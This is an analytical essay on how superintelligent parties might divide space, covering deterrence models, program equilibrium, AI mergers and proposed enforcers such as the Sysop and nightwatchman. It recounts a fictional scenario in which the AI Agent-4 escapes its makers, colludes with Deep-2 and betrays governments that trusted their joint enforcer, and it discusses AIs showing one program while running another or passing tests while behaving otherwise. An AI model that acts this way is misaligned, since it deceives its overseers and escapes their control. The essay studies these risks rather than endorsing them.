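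A holder who can't repel an attack may still be able to deter it by threatening to leave the attacker with little. Suppose an attacker has a 90 percent chance of winning a share worth 100, but the defenders can ruin all but 5 of it before they lose. The attacker's expected gain is then 4.5, so the threat deters any attack that would use up more than 4.5 in resources. If the defenders can ruin only half of the share, the expected gain is 45.

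The threat to burn a galaxy rather than surrender it is more credible than a threat of revenge from a distant galaxy, because defenders about to lose everything give up nothing by carrying it out. It is much less credible against small demands, since few owners would burn a galaxy to keep one star. A patient neighbour could therefore demand one star at a time, as in the model where a state keeps conceding pieces of territory.

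Deterrence also works best in the solar system, where parties can retaliate quickly, while defence works best in distant galaxies, whose owners have the most time to fortify. A partition would have to rely on deterrence at first and on defence later. In between, it would depend on how quickly each party could fortify its share after leaving the solar system.

### Hirshleifer's model of anarchy

Even a peaceful balance uses up resources, because everyone has to stay armed. *Economics of Conflict*, an overview of the field, stresses that arms can serve as a deterrent and a bargaining tool without anyone going to war. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), the economist Jack Hirshleifer studied how long such a balance can last. His examples of anarchy include gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago, miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and male elephant seals fighting over females.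 He insisted that anarchy is different from chaos, because rivals without a ruler can settle into a stable pattern under some conditions.

In a simple version of the model, two sides compete for a fixed stock of resources. Each spends a fraction f of its holdings on arms and consumes the rest. If their arms are A₁ and A₂, they divide the resources in the ratio (A₁/A₂)ᵐ. The exponent m, which economists call decisiveness, measures how much a small advantage in arms affects the division. A side with 10 percent more arms than its rival gets about 5 percent more resources if m is 0.5, and 21 percent more if m is 2.

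The balance lasts only if m is below 1. Suppose both sides always use the same fraction of their resources for arms, and an accident leaves one side with 21 percent more resources than the other, and therefore 21 percent more arms. If m is 0.5, the next contest leaves it only 10 percent ahead, the one after that 5 percent, and the accident soon stops mattering. If m is 1.5, its lead grows to 33 percent, then 54, then 90, and after six contests it has almost nine times its rival's resources.

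When m is below 1, the model also gives the cost of peace. Resources buy arms and arms win resources, so the two effects compound, and the sides divide the stock in the ratio (f₁/f₂)ᵏ, where k = m/(1 − m). If side 1 gets a proportion p of the stock, it consumes p(1 − f₁). It does best where a little more spending on arms wins exactly as much as it uses up:

k(1 − p)/f₁ = 1/(1 − f₁)

Two equal sides each get half, so p = ½ and f/(1 − f) = k/2, which simplifies to f = m/(2 − m). The same steps for n equal sides give f = m(n − 1)/(n − m).

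| Decisiveness (m) | Spent on arms, two sides | Spent on arms, ten sides | Left for each of two sides, from a stock of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 18% | 44 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 47% | 33 |
| 0.8 | 67% | 78% | 17 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 94% | 5 |

Anarchy also lasts only if each side keeps enough income to survive. If each of two sides needed 25 from a stock of 100, the balance would fail once m passed two-thirds, well before it reached 1. A galaxy would give its owner far more than anyone needs to survive. But if people can copy themselves and each copy becomes an independent rival, the number of sides could grow until each had barely enough.

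Nobody knows the value of m for a war between stars. Distance should keep it low, since a slightly stronger attacker would lose its advantage on the way. A better weapon design could raise m if the side that had it won every battle. The sides in Hirshleifer's model also fight on equal terms, so the table leaves out any advantage that fortifications give a defender. Such an advantage would lower the spending needed for peace.

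Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, reached a more hopeful conclusion by treating each side as a group of people. Everyone in a group benefits if it wins, but each member would prefer that others did the fighting. With this included, the balance stays stable even with m above 1 and strict income requirements, although it becomes easier to upset as m rises. Members' reluctance to fight might restrain a country that owned a million galaxies, but a single AI running them would have no such members, so Hirshleifer's limit may apply better to superintelligent parties than to human ones.

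### Producers and predators in the laboratory

Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory*, tested a related model on students at the University of Pittsburgh. In each of 30 rounds, students in groups of ten chose to be producers or predators, although the instructions used neutral labels. Producers divided their time between making goods and defending them, and predators took what they could. Predation counted 3.4 times as much as defence in deciding who got the goods.

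In theory, seven of the ten students should become predators and earn 60 cents a round, while the three producers spend 70 percent of their time on defence and earn 41 cents. The three groups came fairly close to this in the last ten rounds, when they averaged slightly more than seven predators and producers spent 56 percent of their time on defence. One group did much worse. Its producers spent only 29 percent of their time on defence in those rounds, and twice all ten students chose to be predators, so nobody produced anything to steal.

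Three more groups had an eleventh student who acted as a ruler. Before each round the ruler announced how much time every producer had to spend on defence, and the ruler earned the same as a producer. If the ruler chose 80 percent, producing paid better than predation whatever the others did, and everyone could earn $1.20. The rulers worked this out by about the tenth round. In the last ten rounds they set defence at 79 percent on average, and fewer than one student in ten was a predator. Earnings for the session averaged $34.95, compared with $28.60 in the groups without a ruler.

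Supporters of an enforcer can point to the higher earnings under a ruler, but defence alone stopped the stealing, as believers in self-defence would expect. The ruler didn't catch or punish thieves. It helped by setting the level of defence first, publicly and irrevocably. A holder might manage the same without a ruler by showing its neighbours finished fortifications. Duffy and Kim also guaranteed the ruler's honesty by tying its pay to the producers', which is harder to do with a real government.

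The peace was fragile. All three rulers tried lowering defence from 80 to 70 percent, hoping the others would keep producing and everyone could gradually disarm. Each time, between four and eight of the ten students turned to predation in the same round. The peace was also wasteful. With no theft and no defence, each student would have made $6 a round, five times what they earned under a successful ruler.

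Most of that waste came from a technology that favoured theft. If predation counts θ times as much as defence, producers are safe once they spend more than θ/(1 + θ) of their time on defence. For θ = 3.4, that threshold is 77 percent, which the rulers had to round up to 80. If defence counted ten times as much as predation, the threshold would be 9 percent, and at a hundred times as much it would be 1 percent. So if Ćirković is right that defenders have an advantage of orders of magnitude, holders of shares could deter each other from theft by using a small part of what they own for defence.

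Earlier experiments suggest that people respond to how easy it is to take from others. Duffy and Kim describe one by Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in which pairs of players produced less when the rules made taking easier. Under some rules, the poorer player also caught up with the richer one over time. In another experiment, Carter and Anderton (2001) found more predation when they made it more effective. The poorer player's gains might worry the owners of large shares, since a party with little to protect can put more of its effort into taking.

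### Harms that cross every border

The main objection to self-defence is that some harms would get through a fortified border. Stone looked for "galactic x-risks", events that could ruin the prospects of a spacefaring civilisation of any size, and listed ten kinds. Most of the dangerous cases keep spreading by themselves. Volcanoes, asteroids and nuclear wars aren't on the list, because settlers on other worlds would survive them, and even an exploding star reaches only its own neighbourhood.

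Vacuum decay is the clearest example. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, enough energy packed into a small volume might tip one spot into a lower state. The change would spread at the speed of light and tear apart all matter in its path. Nobody could see it coming, because no warning can travel faster than light. Another possible example is strange matter, a hypothetical and very stable form of matter that might convert ordinary matter on contact. Stone thinks an advanced civilisation might be able to push strange matter away with gravitational waves, but knows of no defence against vacuum decay.

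The sequel adds two worries. If anything can travel faster than light, an attack could arrive before its target knew about it. Or somebody might think of an idea so contagious and harmful that it destroys every civilisation that hears it. Ćirković's point that ideas travel more easily than armies becomes a reason for concern here, since a share with perfect fortifications would still receive messages. He expects resistance to bad ideas to improve as the ideas do, much as antivirus software improves in response to new viruses.

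Deterrence can't prevent an accidental catastrophe or stop someone who is willing to die causing one, and nobody would be left afterward to retaliate. Stone thinks the most likely culprit would be someone who set off the catastrophe on purpose, to end terrible suffering somewhere in the galaxy.

Lukas went through the first essay's list and rejected much of it.

| Danger | Stone: could it happen? | Stone: would it end a galactic civilisation? | Lukas's reply |
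|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | An advanced civilisation could spot them and destroy them early |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | It may be possible in nature but impossible to trigger |
| Social collapse or loss of values | 10% | 100% | A real worry, but it wouldn't spread everywhere from one place |
| A destructive superintelligence | 100% | 80% | Defence probably beats attack |
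| Hostile aliens | 75% | 90% | Defence probably beats attack |

They argued longest about vacuum decay. Stone said a sufficiently advanced technology could bring about anything that physics permits. Lukas's counterexample was a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms. Physicists can work out how it would behave, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms. Similarly, a lower energy state might exist that no machine could reach. Lukas still thought vacuum decay might be important. Stone agreed with most of the other objections.

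If Lukas is right, self-defence deals with everything on the list except a few dangerous experiments. The parties would then need someone to prevent those experiments, but owners could defend their own borders.

### A small risk taken a million times

Settling more places protects a civilisation against local disasters, because a disaster in one place leaves the others unharmed. It has the opposite effect on disasters that spread, since each new settlement is another place where one could start. If each of N independent star systems has a probability q of setting off such a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is

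1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If each system has a one-in-a-million risk, 100,000 systems face a combined risk of about 10 percent, a million face 63 percent, and ten million are almost certain to be destroyed. Stone quotes Ord's remark that 100 billion settled systems would go through 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century. To keep their combined risk below one percent per century, each system's risk would have to stay below one in ten trillion.

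Ćirković thinks people shouldn't worry about vacuum decay. He considers it pure speculation whether our vacuum is stable, and applies the "asteroid test", under which a man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the largest natural risk that people can't avoid. He puts the traditional figure for a deadly asteroid at about one in 100 million per year. The test makes sense for one planet, but if a million star systems each took a risk of that size each year, and each could destroy all the others, their combined risk would be 1 percent in a year and 63 percent in a century.

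The multiplication applies only if the catastrophe is possible, and if vacuum decay is impossible, it is impossible in every system, however many are settled. Stone's estimate of the chance that any of these catastrophes is real, and able to destroy a galactic civilisation, varies between 20 and 70 percent "depending on the day". Multiplying this by the 63 percent gives an overall chance of disaster between 13 and 44 percent. The energy required is also unknown. Far fewer parties could run an experiment that needed the output of a whole galaxy than one that needed the output of a single star.

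The formula also assumes that the systems decide independently. If the same AI ran all of them, they would all try the experiment or none would. Stone thinks the strongest reason not to worry is that advanced civilisations might come to agree on what matters, or at least agree not to risk destroying everything. That would protect shares without an enforcer, but almost everyone would have to agree. If 999 in every 1,000 systems could be trusted completely, a galaxy with 100 billion settled systems would still have 100 million that couldn't.

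### Regions that drift out of reach

The expansion of space might be the last line of defence, because it carries distant galaxies apart. In the discussion below Stone's first essay, one reader suggested that probes leaving in opposite directions at almost the speed of light would separate at nearly twice that speed, so no disaster could catch them all. Another reader corrected the physics. If two probes each leave home at 70 percent of the speed of light, they move apart at about 94 percent of it, as measured from either one, so a signal from one can still reach the other. Expansion eventually cuts them off from each other, after about 20 billion years according to the second reader, who had asked an AI model. Until then, a disaster that started near the centre would leave survivors only in a thin shell moving outwards ahead of it.

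The outer galaxies pose less of a threat to Earth than this suggests. A ship that left today at almost the speed of light could only just get to the edge of the reachable region, and nothing it set off there could get back to Earth. The same is true of any disaster that settlers start more than halfway to the edge, unless something can travel faster than light. About seven-eighths of the reachable volume lies beyond that halfway point. Each share is therefore exposed to only some of the others, and a civilisation that spread far enough would be very hard to wipe out.

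But a partition is supposed to guarantee each holder its own share, and the survival of others elsewhere in the universe doesn't do that. Expansion also doesn't separate near neighbours. In 100 to 150 billion years it will have cut off the Local Group, the cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and Andromeda, from everything outside, but gravity will still hold the group together. Its hundreds of billions of stars will stay within reach of one another, so anything one owner sets off could affect the others' shares.

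## Whether AIs could bind each other without a separate enforcer

The commitment problem exists because nobody can check today what a rival will do once it is stronger. A government can't show another government the decisions it will make in twenty years. Some people expect advanced AIs to come close to doing so, because an AI is a program that its rivals could read. In the earlier example of two sides dividing a galaxy's energy, the declining side would have no reason to fight if it could read its rival's code and see that the rival would keep to the original terms however the odds of winning changed.

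If AIs could bind each other, the third premise of the argument for an enforcer would no longer apply, because a holder who stood to gain by breaking a promise would be unable to break it. To do this, rivals might stay separate and show each other their code, or they might jointly build a single successor to replace them.

### Programs that read each other

Two neighbours must each decide once, at the same moment, whether to attack the other. If both hold back, each gets 2. If both attack, each gets 0. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 3 and the victim loses 1. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which holding back counts as cooperating and attacking as defecting. Because there is only one round, neither can punish the other later.

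In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers a game in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program and then makes the player's choice. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the two programs are identical and otherwise defects. Both programs then cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 0. Tennenholtz calls this pair a program equilibrium because neither player can do better by changing only their own program. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so letting programs read each other makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

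The same method works for any number of players. Each program specifies the agreed action for every player and the punishment the others will impose on anyone who submits a different program. The method can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself if all the others acted against it. AIs that read each other's code could therefore uphold a very unequal division as easily as an equal one, and they would still have to bargain over which to choose.

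### Cooperation by proof

Peace would be fragile if each AI cooperated only with programs whose code exactly matched its own. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy of such a program is enough to make the other defect. Superintelligences from rival countries would be very unlikely to have identical code.

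In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) replaced the comparison with a search for a proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, since each will cooperate only if the other provably does. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a formal system can prove that a statement's provability would imply its truth, then it can prove the statement itself. The argument has four steps.

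1. If there is a proof that the first FairBot cooperates, the second will find it and cooperate, and the same holds the other way round.
2. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, both will cooperate.
3. The formal system can prove step 2 from the text of the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds the proof, and they do.

This works even if the two FairBots use different programming languages. It also works if they search only for proofs up to some length, provided the limit is high enough. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, achieves something similar without proofs. His program usually simulates its opponent and copies its action, but with a small probability it cooperates without simulating, which stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based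 Program Equilibria*, note that programs of this type respond the same way to any two opponents that behave alike, so a stray comment in an opponent's code doesn't affect the response.

Programs of this kind do not always protect a party that cooperates unconditionally. FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, though it could get more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues considered this wasteful, so they designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBots cooperate with each other and with FairBot, but exploit the unconditional cooperator. A division of resources that relied on PrudentBots would protect holders who retaliate, but would let them seize the resources of holders who never do, such as a pacifist monastery.

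Trusting by default is dangerous too. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) matched a program that defects unless it can prove its opponent will cooperate against one that cooperates unless it can prove its opponent will defect. They proved that the suspicious program exploits the trusting one, however long both can search for a proof.

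### Whether the code on show is the code that runs

All these results assume that each player sees the program that will make the decision, and that nothing outside the program can act. In Tennenholtz's setting, a shared computer runs everyone's programs, so the first condition holds. Rival superintelligences would have no such computer unless they built one. Without one, a superintelligence could display one program and run another. Even if it ran the program it displayed, a weapons factory it had set up earlier could run something else.

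Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to its opponent but acts differently, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game in which nobody reads any code. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both players defect. Testing an AI from the outside allows such a swap, because an AI that behaves well on the test cases can behave differently everywhere else.

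Partial transparency can still help programs cooperate. In simulations where successful programs spread through a population, Duclaux and colleagues found that cooperation generally rose as programs had more information about their opponents. With full transparency and eight types of program, every starting population they tried ended in complete cooperation. When they added two more types, 97.5 percent of starting populations did.

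The reliability that inspectors need depends on what a cheat could win. Let R be the value of keeping the peace, T the value of cheating without being caught, and P the value of being caught. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, cheating doesn't pay as long as

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

In the prisoner's dilemma above, R = 2, T = 3 and P = 0, so catching one cheat in three is enough. The requirement is stricter for the evenly matched sides in the earlier example of a galaxy's energy. Suppose each side has half the resources, a secret attack would win all of them, and getting caught would start a war worth 0.45 to each side. Inspectors then have to catch at least 91 percent of cheats. They also have to avoid false alarms, which could start a war between honest parties.

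It is unclear whether anyone could read an AI that well. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, a sceptical online post, compares AIs reading each other's source code to humans trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans. The behaviour of today's systems depends on billions of numbers that researchers only partly understand. Superintelligences might understand these numbers far better. They might also put their weapons under the control of much simpler programs written so that rivals could check them.

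### Language models as readers of code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models predict behaviour from code. They collected 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed comments and strategy names, and 84 percent when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Much stronger models released since would probably score higher. But people wrote these programs to play the game, not to hide an attack, so the scores are a poor guide to how many disguised cheats a model would catch.

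In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had AI agents write programs to play against each other over ten rounds. Before each new round, the agents saw their opponent's previous program and rewrote their own. Some agents were told to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceivers did little better than their opponents. The researchers then used the scores to simulate a population in which successful types spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the population could settle on all honest cooperators or all deceivers, depending on the starting mix. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the agents that simply maximised their score always took over.

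The programs relied most on reading their opponents' code in the first round. After that, the agents responded more to how earlier rounds had gone. A record of past behaviour is useful when the stakes in each round are small, but even a thousand years of peace would be much less reassuring if a neighbour needed only one successful attack to win.

### Merging into one successor

Rival AIs could avoid having to inspect each other's code by merging. In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list, Dai (2008) compares AIs to companies, which can cooperate by trading or by merging. Trading partners have to bargain and enforce contracts. A merged company avoids much of this but has to stop its managers and staff from putting their own interests first, a problem Dai argues a merged AI would not have. The rivals would build a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals, then transfer all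 their information and property to it. They would have to verify only the new AI, as they built it, which Dai thinks is much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. They could build it at a site both monitored, hand over their resources in small steps, and then shut themselves down.

The reason for using a weighted average is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955, which Mongin (1994) restates. Suppose that each party ranks gambles by expected utility, which is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability and added up, and that the successor does the same. Suppose also that whenever every party is indifferent between two gambles, so is the successor. Then the successor's utility u must be a weighted sum of the parties' utilities:

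u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

The a's are the weights, and b is a constant that doesn't affect any choice.

Other formulas fail because they can give the successor a preference that neither party shares. Suppose the successor multiplied two parties' utilities and had to choose between two coin tosses. The first gives everything to one party or the other, so their utilities are 1 and 0 or 0 and 1. The second satisfies both parties completely or gives both nothing, so their utilities are both 1 or both 0. Each party's expected utility is ½ either way, so both are indifferent. But the product averages 0 for the first toss and ½ for the second, so the successor would prefer the second.

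A successor that maximizes a weighted sum of the parties' utilities may not give each party a share of resources that matches its weight. Suppose one party wants gardens, the other wants computers, and each values every extra galaxy as much as the last. If the weights are 51 percent for gardens and 49 percent for computers, the successor maximizes the sum by building gardens in every galaxy. If utility instead rises with the square root of the number of galaxies, weights of 60 and 40 percent lead to a split of about 69 to 31. Parties who want a guaranteed amount would have to write it into the successor's goal as a separate rule.

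Weights also have to change over time if the parties disagree about the facts. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies two parties who build one machine and want a plan that can't be improved for one without making it worse for the other. Critch shows that the machine must judge each party's goals by that party's own beliefs, and must multiply each party's weight by the probability that the party had given to whatever the machine observes. This differs from Dai's earlier suggestion to average the parties' beliefs and average their goals.

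Suppose two parties start with equal weights, and one gives a new type of power plant a 90 percent chance of working while the other gives it 30 percent. If it works, the weights become 75 and 25 percent. After a second result that favors the first party by the same ratio, they become 90 and 10. Both parties would accept these terms at the start because each expects its own predictions to be more accurate. But one of them could lose nearly all its influence this way without a fight. Harsanyi's fixed weights are right only when the parties have the same beliefs.

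Merging may also be impossible for some AIs. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* objects that AIs may have no explicit utility functions to combine, in which case they would be no better at merging than humans are. One reply is that some AIs will have goals that are easy to separate from the rest of their code, and these might merge and outcompete the others. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it probably couldn't merge with one that doesn't. Human control might then put an AI at a disadvantage.

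Dai thought in 2008 that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its own supremacy. Dai thought minds that couldn't merge might each rewrite themselves to pursue the same combined goal. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, likewise argues that agents who want the full gains from trade should all maximise the same weighted sum, even if they remain separate. But Dai thought that minds rewriting themselves might need a trusted third party to verify the changes, and asked who could do this once only two blocs were left.

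Once AIs have completed a merger, there are no rivals left to police, but the resources are no longer divided. One agent directs all of them according to the full merged target.

### Consensus-1

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario in which rivals build a new AI together but keep their separate goals. It takes the idea of a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1 from an earlier scenario, *AI 2027*.

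In the story, an American AI called Agent-4 escapes from its makers and allies itself with Deep-2, China's leading AI. Both have goals of their own. They gain access to weapons in many countries, but put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent. A third AI, Elara-3, is loyal to the United States and would probably win a war, but wants to avoid the deaths it would cause. The three agree to divide space. Deep-2 gets 50 percent, Agent-4 gets 25 percent, and Elara-3 manages the other 25 percent for the United States and its allies.

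Agent-4 and Deep-2 could trust each other earlier because neither could seize power alone. That doesn't work for the three-way deal, because Elara-3 might soon become strong enough to defeat the other two, or they might find a decisive weapon first. So the three design Consensus-1 to hold each of them to its quota. Publicly, its job is to enforce an arms control treaty. Only the highest levels of the US government know about the division of space.

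This requires physical measures as well as good code. Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and factories need nearly a year to make enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90 percent of the computing power used for AI, cut the fast connections between many of the remaining chips, and search for hidden data centres and weapons laboratories. Even at the end, the three AIs are only fairly confident that they have built the deal into Consensus-1's goals.

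Consensus-1 acts as the impartial arbiter that Agent-4 and Deep-2 intended, and the two AIs get three-quarters of space. Many governments had trusted Consensus-1 without being able to understand it. The Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes realise too late that the two AIs have betrayed them, and fall.

The good outcome for the AIs is weak evidence that such a deal would hold, because the writer also considered a breakdown plausible and chose the version that was easier to work out. The design is more informative, because the three AIs are much better than humans at checking code, yet they still build a separate enforcer, Consensus-1, and give it control of most of the world's computing power. Designing it together means they don't have to trust one another, but they still need it. The writer also tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected the interests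 of many nations, but ran into problems with both.

### A shared definition of a breach

Parties who bind themselves through readable code could spread enforcement among themselves so that no single agent was strong enough to take everything, which would be an advantage over Consensus-1. Such code might also suit distant galaxies, where punishment would arrive too late, because probes that were unable to invade would never need punishing. But probes build new machines and may rewrite their own code, so somebody would have to keep checking them, and an inspector on Earth would see the code of a probe in Andromeda as it was two million years earlier.

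The parties would also have to agree on what they were forbidding. The prisoner's dilemma has only two moves, which everybody can tell apart, but it is harder to say whether the astronomers' giant computer, which could also design missiles, breaks a ban on weapons. If one party's code classifies the computer as a weapon and the other's doesn't, the first party may punish a neighbour who has kept every promise as the neighbour understood it. So the parties could do without a single enforcer, but they would still need the definitions and prohibitions that make up a thin target.

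An agreement would not bind anyone who never joined it, just as France, England and the Dutch were not bound when Spain and Portugal divided the world. FairBot can only defect against a program it can't verify. The members could agree to contain outsiders by force, but they would then be acting as an enforcer towards them.

Outsiders could be victims as well as threats. Hanson suggested that humans could retire comfortably among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. In the later post, Dai replies that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use laws among themselves, so humans couldn't count on those laws to protect them. Humans also can't publish their own source code or check a superintelligence's without help. They would need an AI to represent them in setting the terms, as Elara-3 does for the United States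 and its allies, and they would have to trust that AI before relying on anything it signed.

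## What an enforcer would have to be able to do

In the story where three rival AIs divide space among themselves, their enforcer, Consensus-1, ends up running on most of the world's AI chips. Other proposed enforcers range from a guard that people would hardly notice to a machine that controls every atom in the solar system. They differ mainly in what they may stop and how far their power reaches.

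### From the minimal state to the AI Nanny

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick defended a minimal state, also called the nightwatchman state, which only protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces their contracts. Even this requires a monopoly on force, so the state has to break up private militias as well as arrest thieves. But Nozick's state rules one territory and is much stronger than its citizens, while a shared enforcer might not be much stronger than superintelligent owners of galaxies.

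In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) imagined an enforcer with no such limits. A superintelligence called the Sysop, short for system operator, would underlie all the matter in human space, much as an operating system underlies the programs on a computer. It would offer each of the six billion people then alive an equal share of the solar system, or the choice of staying on Earth. Each share would have about a third of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres, nearly all of it from the Sun. Owners could do what they liked with their matter, but a command to turn it into, say, a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would fail with an "illegal operation" error.

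Yudkowsky thought separate territories, each with its own superintelligence, would go wrong whether attack or defence had the advantage. If attack had the advantage, one of them would sooner or later turn out to be an aggressor and conquer everyone it could reach. If defences were unbreakable, a ruler could torture trillions of minds and nobody could intervene. He said he would drop the idea of a Sysop if someone showed that neither problem was real, or that a Sysop wouldn't help. The Sysop might also have to limit reproduction, since digital people could copy themselves until nobody had enough to live on. Yudkowsky suggested that anyone who created a new person should have to hand over a minimum amount of matter, energy or computing power.

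The Sysop is an example of a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) writes that a singleton's powers include preventing any threat to its own supremacy and controlling major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. An enforcer able to stop every party would need the first power but much less of the second, because the partition would already have settled who owns what.

A singleton can be unobtrusive, and it need not be a single machine. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent one might only maintain a few background conditions, and that those living under it might hardly notice it. A moral code could also serve as a singleton if its followers favoured one another and could check who else followed it, so that everyone had an incentive to join. But a government of the whole Earth wouldn't be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach, because the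 colonies could threaten it.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed a temporary AI Nanny, about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have worldwide surveillance, a huge force of robots and orders to block any technology that threatened its work. It would also try to abolish disease and scarcity, which goes well beyond what a partition needs. Within 200 years it would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI. The 2012 paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* also considers a Nanny that would hold back dramatically superhuman AI forever.

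Goertzel's Nanny has strong inhibitions against changing its goals or quickly making itself smarter, which he thinks would make it much easier to build than an AI that stays benevolent while redesigning itself. According to *Nanny AI*, an encyclopedia-style entry, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that a safe Nanny would require solving most of the same problems. Limiting how quickly the Nanny can get smarter also creates a problem for a partition. Goertzel expects it to spot rival projects as easily as a clever person could supervise a room full of chimpanzees, but this works only while everyone it supervises remains far less intelligent than it is.

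The gatekeeper in the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) has a narrower task. The Future of Life Institute's *Summary of 12 AI Aftermath Scenarios* describes it as a superintelligence that interferes only as much as it must to prevent the creation of another. The gatekeeper would protect shares from a rival superintelligence but not from an invasion with lesser weapons. *Pause at least after unipolarity*, a 2026 post, combines this ban with Nozick's monopoly on force. It predicts that some power will gain something like a worldwide monopoly on violence, and expresses the hope that countries will stay sovereign in everything except military matters and building stronger AIs.

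### Handing over the missiles

Plan A, *AI 2040*'s plan for the United States and China, gives AIs the final say over weapons and leaves ordinary politics to people. Humans give up what *Introducing Plan A* calls the "sovereignty layer" of government and keep what it calls the "policy layer". The American president and China's leader would still make day-to-day decisions. But if somebody attempted a coup and tried to launch nuclear missiles for no reason, the AI controlling the missiles would refuse.

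Humans make this transfer only once they are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, which the plan places around 2040. At that point the AIs are about as capable as the best human experts. Alexander would give the AIs until 2100 to build a superintelligence if they needed that long to be sure it was safe.

Controlling existing missiles doesn't guarantee that an AI will detect new ones. Plan A reduces this danger by confining AI-driven industry to special economic zones that all parties monitor. The line between sovereignty and policy may also be hard to maintain. One of the plan's writers at the AI Futures Project said in a discussion of the epilogue that by that stage people should in practice mostly be handing things over to the AIs.

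### A guard on every probe

Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) applies Nozick's idea to relations between countries. The night watchman, an artificial superintelligence (ASI), would prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the creation of rival superintelligences that it couldn't trust. It would also stop anyone from claiming space too early. Neyman compares such claims to a 1700 treaty in which England gave up Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way outside Earth. Nobody today would feel bound by it, because the countries signing it couldn't have known what they were giving away. So if Singapore bought a large part of the reachable universe from other countries and sent probes to settle it, the night watchman should stop the probes.

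Forethought extends the idea beyond the solar system. A probe sent to settle another star would have to carry a copy of the nightwatchman, so people would have to finish designing the nightwatchman before the probe could leave. Forethought would accept a delay for this, perhaps until technology is close to its limits and people know which dangers the nightwatchman has to guard against. Very slow probes, and probes that can't reproduce, could in principle leave without a copy because they pose no threat.

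Once the settlers arrive, the nightwatchman has to stay stronger than anyone else in the colony. The settlers will build factories and new AIs that could overtake it, so it may have to monitor both. Each new superintelligence must either share the nightwatchman's aims or be unable to interfere with it. The nightwatchman, or a delegate it trusts, probably also has to inspect how the settlers use their computers, because a forbidden experiment or a simulated torture chamber might look like ordinary computing from outside. The settlers govern themselves in everything else.

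If settlers later send out probes of their own, each probe needs its own copy of the nightwatchman, so the number of copies grows with the number of settlements. The nightwatchman also blocks launches that break agreed limits on racing, such as a rule against burning up a star to reach the next one slightly sooner.

Settlers in different places can choose to have their nightwatchmen enforce a contract. This would help trading partners who live too far apart to check on each other, such as Earl on Earth and Andy in Andromeda. A nightwatchman in Andromeda could inspect Andy's computers from the first day and make him keep to the contract, so Earl wouldn't have to rely on news that was millions of years old. Forethought are less sure whether nightwatchmen should also collect taxes, for example to pay for defence against aliens.

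A legitimate authority can change the rules. If everyone votes for a new prohibition, or someone discovers a new way to destroy the universe, the authority sends a message to every nightwatchman. Forethought doesn't expect to need many warnings about new dangers, because scientists will probably have found most of them before the first probes leave. The updates would be slow. A vote on Earth would take about 2.5 million years to affect Andromeda, and the expansion of space will eventually carry many settlements too far away to receive messages.

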